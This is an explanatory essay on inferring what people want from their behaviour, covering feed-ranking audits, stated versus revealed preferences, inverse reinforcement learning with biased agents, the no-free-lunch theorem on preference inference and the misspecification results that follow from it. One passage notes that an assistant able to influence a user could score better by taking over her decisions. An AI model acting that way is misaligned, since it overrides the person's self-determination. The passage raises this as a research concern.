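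Inverse reinforcement learning that assumed the correct two-system model inferred that only system 1 liked donuts. In one version of the model, system 1 anticipates that system 2 will resist later, and in another it doesn't. An algorithm that wrongly assumed system 1 lacked this foresight was as wrong about the dieter's preferences as the rational model had been. The opposite error was less serious, because the algorithm still ranked the preferences correctly. Peysakhovich says it is an open question which version better describes real people, so adding a second system doesn't guarantee a better estimate.

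The detour is a clue that the person felt tempted, because someone who felt no temptation would have no reason to take it. Milli analyses a related theory in which people first choose a menu of options and then, under temptation, choose from it. The learner must account for temptation to recover what the person wanted beforehand. It can then do so from comparisons between menus. For *n* items, the number of comparisons needed is roughly proportional to *n*² log *n*, or *n* log *n* for an approximate answer.

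Buying only small bags of Doritos is a choice of menu, because it limits what the buyer can choose later. Similarly, if Mara set her email program to hold anything she wrote after ten o'clock until the morning, that setting would be better evidence of how she feels about her late-night emails than the emails themselves. However, this kind of evidence exists only for people who anticipate the temptation and take steps to resist it.

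### What audits of real feeds found

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined whether a real platform misreads its users in this way. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, they studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

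Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with tweets in chronological order, which suggests that they preferred it. But users' ratings supported this only weakly. They rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones, where a standard deviation measures how widely ratings typically vary. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's selection 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's selection also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24.

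Engagement was a better guide than recency to what people said they wanted overall and a worse one for politics, though the differences were small. But recency is a weak baseline, because a chronological feed takes no account of the reader's interests beyond whom they follow. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested one explanation for such gaps, that people choose differently when they choose quickly. The study compared two Facebook algorithms: News Feed, which ranks friends' posts, and People You May Know, which ranks possible new friends. People scroll through posts quickly but consider new friends more carefully. Respondents to a separate survey of 300 people confirmed that they put more thought into choosing friends.

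For News Feed, 662 people in the US shared their screens over Zoom. Researchers recorded the first 60 posts in each feed, and participants rated how much they wanted to see each post that came from a person. Among posts that a participant wanted to see equally, those from friends of the participant's own race appeared 1.19 places higher on average. The ratings showed no significant preference for friends of the same race. For People You May Know, with 436 participants, Agan and colleagues found no such gap in placement, and their data make a gap of more than about 0.19 places unlikely. An audit of 200 people in India, which compared Hindus and Muslims, found a gap of 1.11 places in News Feed and no clear gap in People You May Know, though the second estimate was less precise.

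This fits the explanation, but the two algorithms differ in other ways too. The comparison is also uneven, because participants rated posts by how much they wanted to see them, but rated suggested friends by how familiar they were.

A laboratory experiment isolated the effect of speed better. Its 981 participants chose films recommended by strangers, whose names were randomly assigned to suggest their race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow timer, while others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for the others. But in a second experiment, with 753 white men, the differences were 0.5 points for rushed participants and 0.8 for the others, and neither was statistically significant. Agan and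 colleagues also trained a ranking algorithm on the choices. In both experiments, it favoured people's own group more when trained on the rushed choices. The algorithm's results support their explanation, though the evidence from the human choices alone is mixed.

The Facebook data also show how a ranking algorithm can distort the log it learns from. For 104 users, posts from friends of their own race made up about 45% of the ten they most wanted to see, 51% of the first ten in their feeds, and 60% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. People can react only to posts they see, so their reactions partly reflect the earlier ranking. An algorithm that learns from these reactions may favour the same friends even more.

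*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) examined how people themselves explain the gap. Americans aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources, but didn't react to posts from those sources significantly more often. One participant said that liking a single conspiracy theory post had once brought a flood of similar ones.

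The final sample was only 20 people, and Kim and colleagues had excluded anyone who showed no gap, so the study can't show how common the gap is. The timer and the instruction to react instinctively may also have widened it. The study is more informative about what people do when they have time to think. Each participant built a feed for an invented person from a pool of 15 posts. These feeds resembled an engagement-ranked feed less than random selections did, and participants favoured more trustworthy sources.

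### Ranking by what people say they want

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people are happier with feeds built from their stated preferences, using 400 participants and posts from the social network Bluesky. Everyone first wrote a description of the feed they wanted. Some then answered a language model's interview questions about the feed's purpose, the topics that mattered, and the kinds of post they did and didn't want. The others received similar instructions but had to improve their descriptions without help.

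After the interview, 48% of people preferred the new feed to the one built from their first description, while 29% preferred the old one. Those who had revised alone were almost evenly split. People's first descriptions therefore left out things that mattered to them, and they didn't readily notice this by themselves. For instance, someone who asks for funny posts may not have considered how much sarcasm they can take.

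The strongest field evidence comes from *Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2025), a five-week experiment with more than 3,000 Facebook users. Some of them got a list of popular news outlets that let them follow or unfollow each one with a single click. Of those who got the list with no other information, 73% followed or unfollowed at least one outlet. The list also brought people's selections closer to the mix of political leaning and reliability that they had described as ideal.

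Most participants said they had never really chosen their news pages and had followed whatever Facebook or their friends suggested. Their beliefs about how reliable their pages were had a correlation of only 0.19 with expert ratings, and the pages they followed became more reliable only when the list came with information about reliability. A log of followed pages can therefore misstate what people want for reasons other than temptation. They may never have got round to changing the pages they follow, or they may have been mistaken about what they had chosen.

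A wish to please the researchers is unlikely to be the main reason that participants' reliability improved. Braghieri and colleagues told one group that the researchers had given up their access to the data, and asked for it back only at the end. Reliability improved in this group too.

Changing the ranking itself is harder, because it usually needs the platform's cooperation. In an account published by the Social Science Research Council, researchers describe working with Meta on an experimental version of Facebook's feed that responds to volunteers' feedback over time. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranked people's own Twitter feeds by values they held, and had 141 people judge which of two feeds reflected a given value more. This tested whether people could recognise the change, but not whether it made them better off.

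### The case for trusting choices

An assistant should still consider what people do, because overruling a choice requires deciding which of a person's conflicting wants counts. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's wants count, as does Peysakhovich. Agan and colleagues also call slow, careful decisions "preferences" for convenience, but acknowledge that nobody can definitively know a person's true preferences. It is also unclear whether a person always has a true preference.

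Suppose Mara tells her assistant that she would like to read novels in the evening, but she watches cooking videos instead. The videos may be a temptation, or they may be how she recovers from work, and the novels may be what she thinks she ought to want. If the assistant hides the videos, it imposes one reading of her. If that reading is wrong, the assistant is less likely to find out, because she can no longer show it by watching them. A company that can dismiss its users' choices as impulses has a great deal of power over them, and could easily use that power to justify showing them whatever it already wanted to.

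Quick choices aren't necessarily bad. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues note that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones in familiar situations, where people have had plenty of practice. Even the owner of the pantry wanted to eat fewer Doritos, not to give them up.

What people say can also be biased. They may give answers that make them look good, and they get tired of questions. Agan and colleagues tried to limit the first problem by not telling participants that the study was about race, and none of the 50 people they asked had guessed its subject. Few assistants could hide their purpose so well. People can also state a preference without giving anything up, whereas they usually have to give something up when they choose.

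Following stated preferences can also have unwelcome effects. Milli and colleagues used their Twitter data to simulate a feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's own selection, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People seem to prefer political views like their own even on reflection, which differs from what Agan and colleagues found for race and religion.

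This may partly be because the pool was small, about 20 tweets, and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of them for engagement. Polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. The feeds in Kim and colleagues' study were about as politically mixed as the one ranked by engagement, but its participants chose for an invented person from a deliberately balanced pool. The two studies don't settle whether stated preferences narrow what people see.

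Stated preferences may also be partly a product of the feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of X (formerly Twitter) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made political opinions more conservative. If a feed can change people's opinions, asking them what they want after they have used it doesn't measure their preferences independently of the feed.

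Choices and statements both need interpreting. Choices deserve less weight when people act quickly, rarely revisit a default, or misunderstand the options. Statements deserve less weight when people want to look good or haven't thought about the details.

### Anchoring on one clear signal

The method from Milli's thesis is a partial remedy. It uses one explicit signal to interpret the others. Milli, Belli and Hardt tried this on three days of Twitter notification data from millions of users in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020). They treated whether a user valued a notification as a hidden variable. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, which they assumed nobody presses on a notification they value.

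Suppose, as a simplified example, that users value half of all notifications and press the button on 1% of all notifications. All the presses must come from the half they don't value, so the rate within that half is 2%. If users press the button on only 0.4% of the notifications they reply to, then 0.4/2, or 20%, of those notifications are unwanted, and users value the other 80%. The learner can calculate this without assuming what a reply means, but it must assume that users are equally likely to press the button on an unwanted notification whether or not they reply to it.

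That last assumption can fail. People often open a notification to find out what it is, and only then decide that they don't want more like it. Opened notifications attract more presses partly for this reason, which makes opening look like a sign of dislike. Milli, Belli and Hardt compared a model that ignored this with one that allowed for it. Both started from a 50% probability that the user valued a notification:

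| What the user did | Probability of value, ignoring the effect of opening | Probability of value, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watched the video | 25% | 77% |
| Followed a link | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |

The better model also captured differences that would be hard to specify by hand. Spending a long time in the app after opening a notification from the phone's home screen raised the probability of value to 91%. After a click from the notifications tab inside the app, a long stay made almost no difference and left the probability at 64%, presumably because the user was already on Twitter for some other reason.

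However, the main check on the results was whether they looked sensible. The researchers added the effect of opening after seeing figures that seemed wrong, so their own expectations about what clicks and replies mean influenced which model they chose. They also had to make rough guesses, such as that users valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random. Milli, Belli and Hardt recommend further checks, including whether the results predict what users say in surveys.

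Agan and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which a platform asks a small sample of users what they want, learns which kinds of post attract more engagement than the answers justify, and adjusts the ranking of those posts for everyone. Without survey answers, the platform could compare quick actions, such as lingering, with slower ones, such as writing a comment, and use the difference to estimate what people would choose with more thought.

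The choice of anchor matters a great deal. A like doesn't always mean that someone values a tweet. Milli, Belli and Hardt point out that people also use likes to bookmark tweets or to end a conversation. An assistant that drafted Mara's emails could offer a button marked "Don't suggest this again", which would be harder to misread than a deletion. But such a button works better for things that annoy people than for things that tempt them, so the owner of the smart pantry might never press it for the Doritos.

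## Can behaviour alone settle what a person wants?

If false beliefs and temptation distort people's choices, a learner could model the distortions and correct for them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a learner that does this for two kinds of error. The people in its model can be wrong about facts, such as which restaurants are open, and they can discount hyperbolically, which means that a reward loses value quickly over the first stretch of delay and more slowly after that.

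One version of hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward by 1 + *d*, where *d* is the delay in days. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because $110 divided by 2 is only $55. They also pick $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, because the two are now worth $3.44 and $3.23. On day 30 they change their mind and take the $100.

Some of these people are "naive" and don't foresee the change of mind, while others are "sophisticated" and plan around it. In one scenario, a naive walker sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route but stops at a donut shop on the way. A sophisticated walker takes a longer route to avoid the shop, like the dieters in Peysakhovich's simulation.

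The learner is given only the route. It uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rate, type of planning and random error make that route likely. The walker who ended up in the donut shop was either very erratic or naive. If naive, they must value the café more than the donuts, since they headed for it, but not by enough to walk past the donut shop. If the longer route passes a noodle shop that has closed, another possible explanation is that the walker wanted noodles and didn't know about the closure.

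Allowing for these errors can reverse the conclusion. When someone chose donuts on two walks and the café on one, the learner gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café. A learner that ignored inconsistency over time inferred that they preferred donuts.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen the walker favour the café gave their highest ratings to explanations based on temptation. In another, 71 people explained a route without that background. Their three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the model rated most probable, and temptation ranked below false beliefs and plain preferences. For the set of three walks, 27 of 50 people thought the walker preferred the café, which is close to the model's 59% but also close to an even split. Agreement between the model and human judges doesn't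 establish that either is right, so Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard.

The learner could correct for these errors because researchers had specified which ones to look for. Nobody has a full list of the errors people make, so ideally a learner would infer a person's errors and wants together, from behaviour alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proves that this is impossible without further assumptions.

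### One record, many explanations

Mindermann and Armstrong treat a choice model *p* as a function that takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. They assume the learner already has the full policy, which specifies what Mara would do in every situation, so watching her further would add no information. The learner only has to split the policy into *p* and *R*.

There is no unique way to do this. For any reward function at all, some choice model turns it into Mara's policy, because a choice model can simply return that policy whatever reward function it receives. The table gives five explanations that predict exactly the same behaviour:

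| Explanation | How Mara's wants turn into actions | What Mara wants |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | She plans fairly well but avoids awkward exchanges when tired | Her present post and a good relationship with her manager |
| Perfect maximiser | She always takes the action with the highest reward | Exactly what she does: 1 for each action she takes, 0 for any other |
| Indifferent agent | She would act this way whatever she wanted | Nothing: 0 for every action |
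| Perfect minimiser | She always takes the action with the lowest reward | Anything except what she does: −1 for each action she takes, 0 for any other |
| Sensible, reversed | She acts as the sensible model would if her wants were the opposite | To lose her present post and fall out with her manager |

The method in the last row works for any explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong define the negative of a choice model by (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), so applying −*p* to −*R* gives *p*(*R*) again. The Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and β = −1 is an example.

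The explanations all fit Mara's behaviour, but they have different implications for how to help her. An assistant that believed she was a perfect maximiser would help her carry on exactly as before, including her mistakes. One that believed she was indifferent would have no reason to do anything, and one that believed she was a perfect minimiser would try to stop whatever she was about to do.

Choosing a cautious policy doesn't rule out a large loss either. For any reward function *R*, results can be measured by how much *R* they achieve. If *R* is correct, a policy's loss is the gap between the best possible result and the actual one. If −*R* is correct, its loss is the gap between the actual result and the worst possible one. The two losses add up to the distance from best to worst, so at least one of them is half that distance or more. The assistant can't tell from behaviour whether *R*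 or −*R* is correct, so every policy risks at least half of the greatest possible loss. This is called a "no free lunch" result, meaning a proof that no method can do well without assumptions about the problem.

Mindermann and Armstrong took the result about losses from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on faulty reward signals. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, thought this part added little new and considered the next part, about simplicity, the main contribution.

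### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually favour the simplest. The sensible explanation of Mara's email looks simpler than the idea that she perfectly maximises a bizarre reward function, but whether it is depends on what "simple" means. Mindermann and Armstrong use the most general definition they know of, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

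A program that describes a choice model and a reward function becomes a program for the policy if we add a short instruction to apply the model to the function, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. Conversely, a program for the policy becomes a program for the perfect maximiser if we add instructions to assign reward 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then pick the action with the highest reward. Describing the indifferent agent or the perfect minimiser also takes only a few extra instructions. The complexity of all three is therefore within some small constant *c* of that of the simplest explanation that fits. The sensible explanation and its reversed version differ only by two minus signs, so their complexities are also within *c* of each other.

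Mindermann and Armstrong prove these results on the condition that the programming language can express those few instructions briefly. They acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is just the symbol "0" and every alternative is enormously long. They also give no figure for *c*, although a difference of only ten bits amounts to odds of about 1,000 to 1 if each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability. However, nothing in the proof implies that the sensible explanation would have this advantage.

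They conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue partly that a sensible explanation must contain a great deal of detail about human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full model of a person's choices would have to include such differences. It would also have to settle what counts as rational, which cultures and individuals judge differently. Finally, people have tried for thousands of years to find a simple rule for separating wants from errors, without success. These arguments are plausible, but "sensible" here means only that the explanation fits human judgements about rationality, and nobody has defined those precisely enough to measure their complexity.

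Much of the result holds even if the conjecture is false. If the sensible explanation were as simple as any other, it would roughly tie with the perfect maximiser, the indifferent agent and the perfect minimiser, so a preference for simplicity still wouldn't single it out. The conjecture only affects whether preferring simplicity leads to the wrong explanation or merely fails to identify the right one.

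Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. The extended version of *Occam's razor is insufficient* sketches a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length makes no difference. Requiring a simple reward function does not rule out the indifferent agent, whose reward function is the simplest possible, and requiring a simple choice model does not rule out the maximiser or the minimiser. Requiring the reward function and the choice model to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would allow new degenerate explanations that mix them.

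In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, one of the two researchers compares this with a theory of physics in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish the two theories, but this doesn't matter in practice because they make the same predictions. With preferences it does matter, because an assistant acts on the part of the explanation that the data leave open. One reader of the post described someone who drinks coffee every morning and never takes heroin. One explanation is that they don't really want the coffee but can't wake up without it. Another is that they would want heroin if they tried it, and avoid it by mistake. Both explanations fit the person's behaviour, but almost everyone would find one of them absurd.

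### Adding assumptions about people

Almost everyone would find a degenerate explanation of behaviour absurd, because people rely on more than the behaviour itself when they interpret it. They regularly infer each other's preferences, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation alone. These are called normative assumptions because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as acting reasonably. A learner with these assumptions could rule out most of the degenerate explanations, which is consistent with the theorem.

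One possible assumption is that the process behind a decision reveals its purpose. In an example from the extended version of the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob win, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could see that she based her decision on the cards and ignored Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money.

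That requires knowing which part of Alice's thinking represents the cards. This is easy to find in a program with labelled variables but very hard to find in a brain. In practice we would watch Alice play other games, including some in which she knew Bob's hand. Mindermann and Armstrong agree that this would work, but say it would do so only because we already assume a great deal about people when we interpret those games.

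Some assumptions must also cover what the assistant may do to the person. If Mara pursues her goals imperfectly, an assistant that can influence her behaviour could score better by taking over her decisions, even if it has inferred her reward function correctly. Mindermann and Armstrong note that their formalism doesn't yet capture self-determination. A reward function covering only jobs and salaries would give the assistant no reason to leave decisions to Mara.

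### Learning the errors from data

Writing down assumptions about human error is laborious, and researchers who work with neural networks would rather learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people in small mazes, each with seven squares that held rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, took detours to avoid it, or misjudged risks. Each type also had a version that chose with random error, making twelve versions in all.

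A neural network learned how these people turned rewards into actions. Because of the impossibility result, Shah and colleagues added assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar mazes. One version of the learner also knew the true rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 mazes. The other knew none of them, but it started from a network that planned almost perfectly and adjusted it to fit the data. Shah and colleagues then measured how much reward someone would collect by planning well with the reward function the network had inferred:

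| Treatment of the choice model | Share of the maximum reward, averaged over the twelve types |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be perfect | 67% |
| Assumed to follow the Boltzmann rule | 80% |
| Learned from mazes with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned from a near-perfect starting point | 86% |
| Learned with no such starting point | 3% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. When the simulated person planned perfectly, the learner without the starting point correctly predicted 72% of their actions in new mazes but collected only 3% of the available reward. The learner with the starting point predicted 64% of the actions and collected 88% of the reward. Testing how well an assistant predicts Mara's next action could therefore favour the version with the worst understanding of what she wants.

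Learning the choice model worked better than either fixed assumption, but the neural network planned inaccurately. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed near-perfect choices, the share for the perfect person rose from about 87% to 98%. The exact planner also did better for every biased person who chose without random error. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a neural network outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. However, learning did much better when people chose erratically. For people who followed the Boltzmann rule, the exact planner earned 9% and the learned models about 91%. Real people are surely somewhat erratic, but the study did not test any.

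*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes the idea further by training a model to infer rewards directly from flawed behaviour. Researchers don't have to specify the errors, but the training data must include behaviour whose true rewards somebody already knows. Researchers know the rewards in a maze because they choose them. To use this method on Mara's career, somebody would first have to establish what she and people like her wanted in many cases, which can't be done from behaviour alone.

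### Borrowing people's own interpretations

Language models are another source of assumptions. People often write about why others do things, in novels and advice columns for example, and a model trained on this text learns many of the ways they interpret behaviour. AutoToM already relies on these interpretations for its probability estimates. This is compatible with the theorem because the assumptions come from what people have written about each other, not from the log of the person being studied.

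Knowing how people usually explain behaviour should be enough to dismiss the perfect minimiser, since hardly anyone explains a colleague's email that way, but it helps less where people disagree. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that the order of questions can change what people report about their own values. The 50 people who judged the three walks to the donut shop and the café were almost evenly divided. In such cases, a language model can reproduce the majority view or the range of views, but the majority may be wrong about Mara.

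### When the choice model is slightly wrong

Any set of assumptions that a learner uses will be wrong in places. A choice model that is wrong about the person is misspecified, and more data won't necessarily correct it, because what the learner infers can depend on which situations the data come from. Suppose Mara prefers training staff in the mornings and preparing budgets in the afternoons, but a learner assumes that she has one fixed preference. As it collects more data, it will grow more confident that she prefers training if it sees only her mornings, or budgets if it sees only her afternoons. Either conclusion will predict the data it came from well, so the mistake will appear only when an assistant rearranges her day.

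Simulations suggest that a learner's assumption about a person's errors matters a great deal. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared learners that knew a simulated person's type of error with learners that always assumed the Boltzmann rule. Wrongly assuming the Boltzmann rule harmed the learners' inferences far more than any difference between the types of error did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

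Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small errors in the choice model can lead to large errors in the inferred wants. Their result applies to actions that vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions, they construct a person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the assumed model in every situation, and for whom each recorded action was the most likely one. A learner using the assumed model then infers a reward function whose squared error is more than half of the largest possible. The person's probabilities differ from the model's only at the exact actions in the record, which barely affects their overall behaviour but affects all of the learner's evidence.

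Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, and they prove a more encouraging result under an extra condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that making an option more rewarding never makes a person who already prefers it switch to something else. The average squared error in the inferred reward is then at most 2/*c* times the average error in the choice model, where *c* measures how strongly the condition holds (this is not the *c* in the simplicity argument). This limit falls in proportion to the error in the choice model. But if *c* is only 0.01, the limit is 200 times that error, which may be too large to be useful. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

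Hong and colleagues tested the relationship on a game in which ten people tried to land a spacecraft and tended to crash early because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then gave the learner a series of choice models that ranged from near-perfect play to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the learner inferred where the players were trying to land. This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. The researchers also already had the correct choice model, so they could move straight towards it. Someone improving a model of Mara wouldn't know which changes would bring it closer to the correct one.

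Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors in a choice model are harmless. Two reward functions count as equivalent if, for example, they rank all policies in the same order. An error is harmless only if the person always behaves as the model would predict for some reward function equivalent to their own. Suppose the learner assumes a β of 1 and Mara's is 3. She behaves like someone with a β of 1 whose rewards are three times as large. Tripling the rewards doesn't change the ranking, so the error is harmless. If her β were −1, the error would be harmful, because in a one-off choice the learner would infer the reverse of her ranking.

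That test is all or nothing, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how large the resulting errors can be. They conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. They also criticise how Hong and colleagues measured the distance between reward functions. Suppose one reward function gives Mara's present post 5 and the new one 3, and another gives them 50 and 30. The two agree about which post she prefers, but by the ordinary measure of distance they are about 52 apart. If one function instead gives the posts 0.01 and 0, and the other gives them 0 and 0.01, they disagree about which post she prefers but are only about 0.014 apart. Skalse and Abate use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

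This criticism weakens Hong and colleagues' guarantee, because an error that is small by their measure could still reverse a preference. But Skalse and Abate show only that such cases are possible. Neither group measured how far people depart from the standard choice models in everyday life, so it remains unclear how often an assistant would encounter these cases.

Later work has clarified the conditions for success but has not removed them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a standard variant of the Boltzmann rule can explain any policy that gives every action some chance. The learner can then always find a reward function that fits, even if the person did not choose in the way the rule assumes, so a good fit is no evidence that the reward function is theirs.

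*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more positive. It assumes that a person's behaviour, though imperfect, is what the choice model would predict for a reward function close to their real one. With enough data, the inferred reward function then works about as well in new settings as the person's own behaviour does. This guarantee is useful for learning from a skilled driver, whose mistakes are small. But the owner of the smart pantry behaves as if their attitude to Doritos were very different from what it is, so the assumption fails in the case where help would be most welcome.

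### Whether there is a preference to recover

All of these results assume that the person has a true reward function, even if nobody can find it. Some economists doubt this. They argue that anyone who tries to subtract people's errors is imagining an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, inside a psychology that interferes with them. Kleinberg and colleagues come close to this picture in their model of scrolling, where they treat system 2's preferences as the person's own.

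People's choices often vary with things that seem irrelevant, and it is unclear which choice is mistaken. In an experiment published in 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a mug and asked what they would sell it for. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. The sellers' median valuation was $7.12, and the choosers' was $3.12. Losing a mug probably feels worse than failing to gain one. That would explain the gap, but we still wouldn't know whether the sellers valued the mug too highly or the choosers valued it too little.

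Suppose Mara leans towards a new job when her manager mentions the salary first, and towards her current one when the manager mentions the hours first. With all the facts, a perfect memory, unlimited time to think and complete self-control, she would recognise that the order is irrelevant. But her reasons might still not settle which job is better, and she might then choose whichever attracted her more at that moment. It is hard to say what mistake she would be making. A learner that labelled one of her leanings an error and the other her true preference would be inventing the distinction.

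The objection doesn't make every correction arbitrary. If a household pays more than it needs to for identical electricity, we can call this a mistake without imagining an inner agent, because hardly anyone wants to pay more for the same thing. If Mara refuses the post because she wrongly believes it involves weekly travel, her assistant can correct the belief and see whether she still refuses. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's treatment of false beliefs is therefore easier to justify than their treatment of temptation, where someone must decide whether the plan to eat at the café or the later choice of donuts reflects the person's real preference.

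A learner can also leave some options unranked. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed relying on choices that stay the same however the options are presented, and accepting that other choices don't settle what the person prefers. An assistant that followed this advice might record that Mara prefers not to travel, but not which post she prefers. This avoids inferring more than her choices support, but it could leave out what the assistant most needs to know.

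Another answer is to treat the reward function as something the assistant constructs rather than discovers. An assistant that has to draft a reply tonight needs some ranking of the options, and it can construct one that fits most of Mara's behaviour without claiming that the ranking was already in her mind. If she then rejects the draft, the assistant has no reason to treat her rejection as a lapse from her real preferences.

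People also form preferences by thinking about them. The statistician Leonard Savage once made two choices between gambles that together broke his own rules for rational choice. After redescribing the gambles, he reversed one choice and felt he had corrected an error. But a different description might have led him to reverse the other choice instead. If Mara makes up her mind only while talking to her manager on Monday, a log that ends on Sunday won't contain her preference, however complete it is.

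## What does a deleted sentence or an unsent message show?

Mara's log contains a sentence that her manager never saw: "I would rather not take the post". Perhaps this is what she really thinks, because she wrote it before she started worrying about how it would sound. Or perhaps she doesn't stand by it, because she removed it. It depends on why she deleted the sentence, and writers delete text for many reasons:

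| Reason for deleting | What might have happened | What it would imply about Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a slip | She left out a word and meant "I would rather not take the post yet" | She wants whatever the corrected sentence expresses |
| Changing her mind | Seeing the refusal on the screen made her realise she would regret it | She wanted to refuse a minute ago but no longer does |
| Tact | The sentence seemed too blunt for an email | She still doesn't want the post |
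| Fear of the audience | She worried that her manager would hold a refusal against her | She still doesn't want the post, and doesn't want her manager to know |
| Trying out a thought | She typed a refusal to see how it felt, and might have typed an acceptance next | Very little, as she may not have a view yet |
| Moving the text | She cut the sentence to paste it into a message to a friend | She still doesn't want the post, but would rather tell someone else first |
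| Interruption | A phone call broke her train of thought, so she cleared the draft and sent something short | Nothing beyond what the typing already implied |

Her preference is the same whether she was being tactful or was afraid of her manager's reaction, but the two motives call for different help. She might welcome an offer to draft a more gracious refusal if she was being tactful. If she was afraid, the same offer would push her towards revealing something she had decided to keep to herself.

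What Mara typed next makes some of these reasons less likely. If she had been correcting a slip, she would probably have retyped nearly the same sentence, and she wrote something quite different. But "Happy to discuss" fits tact, fear and a change of mind about equally well, since all three could lead to a friendly, noncommittal reply.

### Putting numbers on the deletion

Suppose an assistant starts with a 50% probability that Mara doesn't want the post. If she would type and delete such a line with probability 0.3 when she doesn't want the post, and 0.1 otherwise, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of

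(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 75%

Other assumptions about deletion give other answers:

| Assumption about deletion | Probability of typing and deleting the line if she doesn't want the post | Probability otherwise | Posterior that she doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write what they think, then soften it | 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% |
| People try out both positions | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% |
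| People delete what they don't mean | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% |

Only the ratio between the two probabilities matters. If they were 0.03 and 0.01, the posterior would still be 75%, so a deletion isn't more revealing just because it is unusual.

Each probability covers two events, typing the line and then deleting it. Suppose 60% of people who don't want a post would type the line, compared with 20% of everyone else, and half of those who typed it in each group would then delete it. This gives the 0.3 and 0.1 in the top row. The assistant would already have reached 75% when Mara finished typing, and the deletion would not change that figure.

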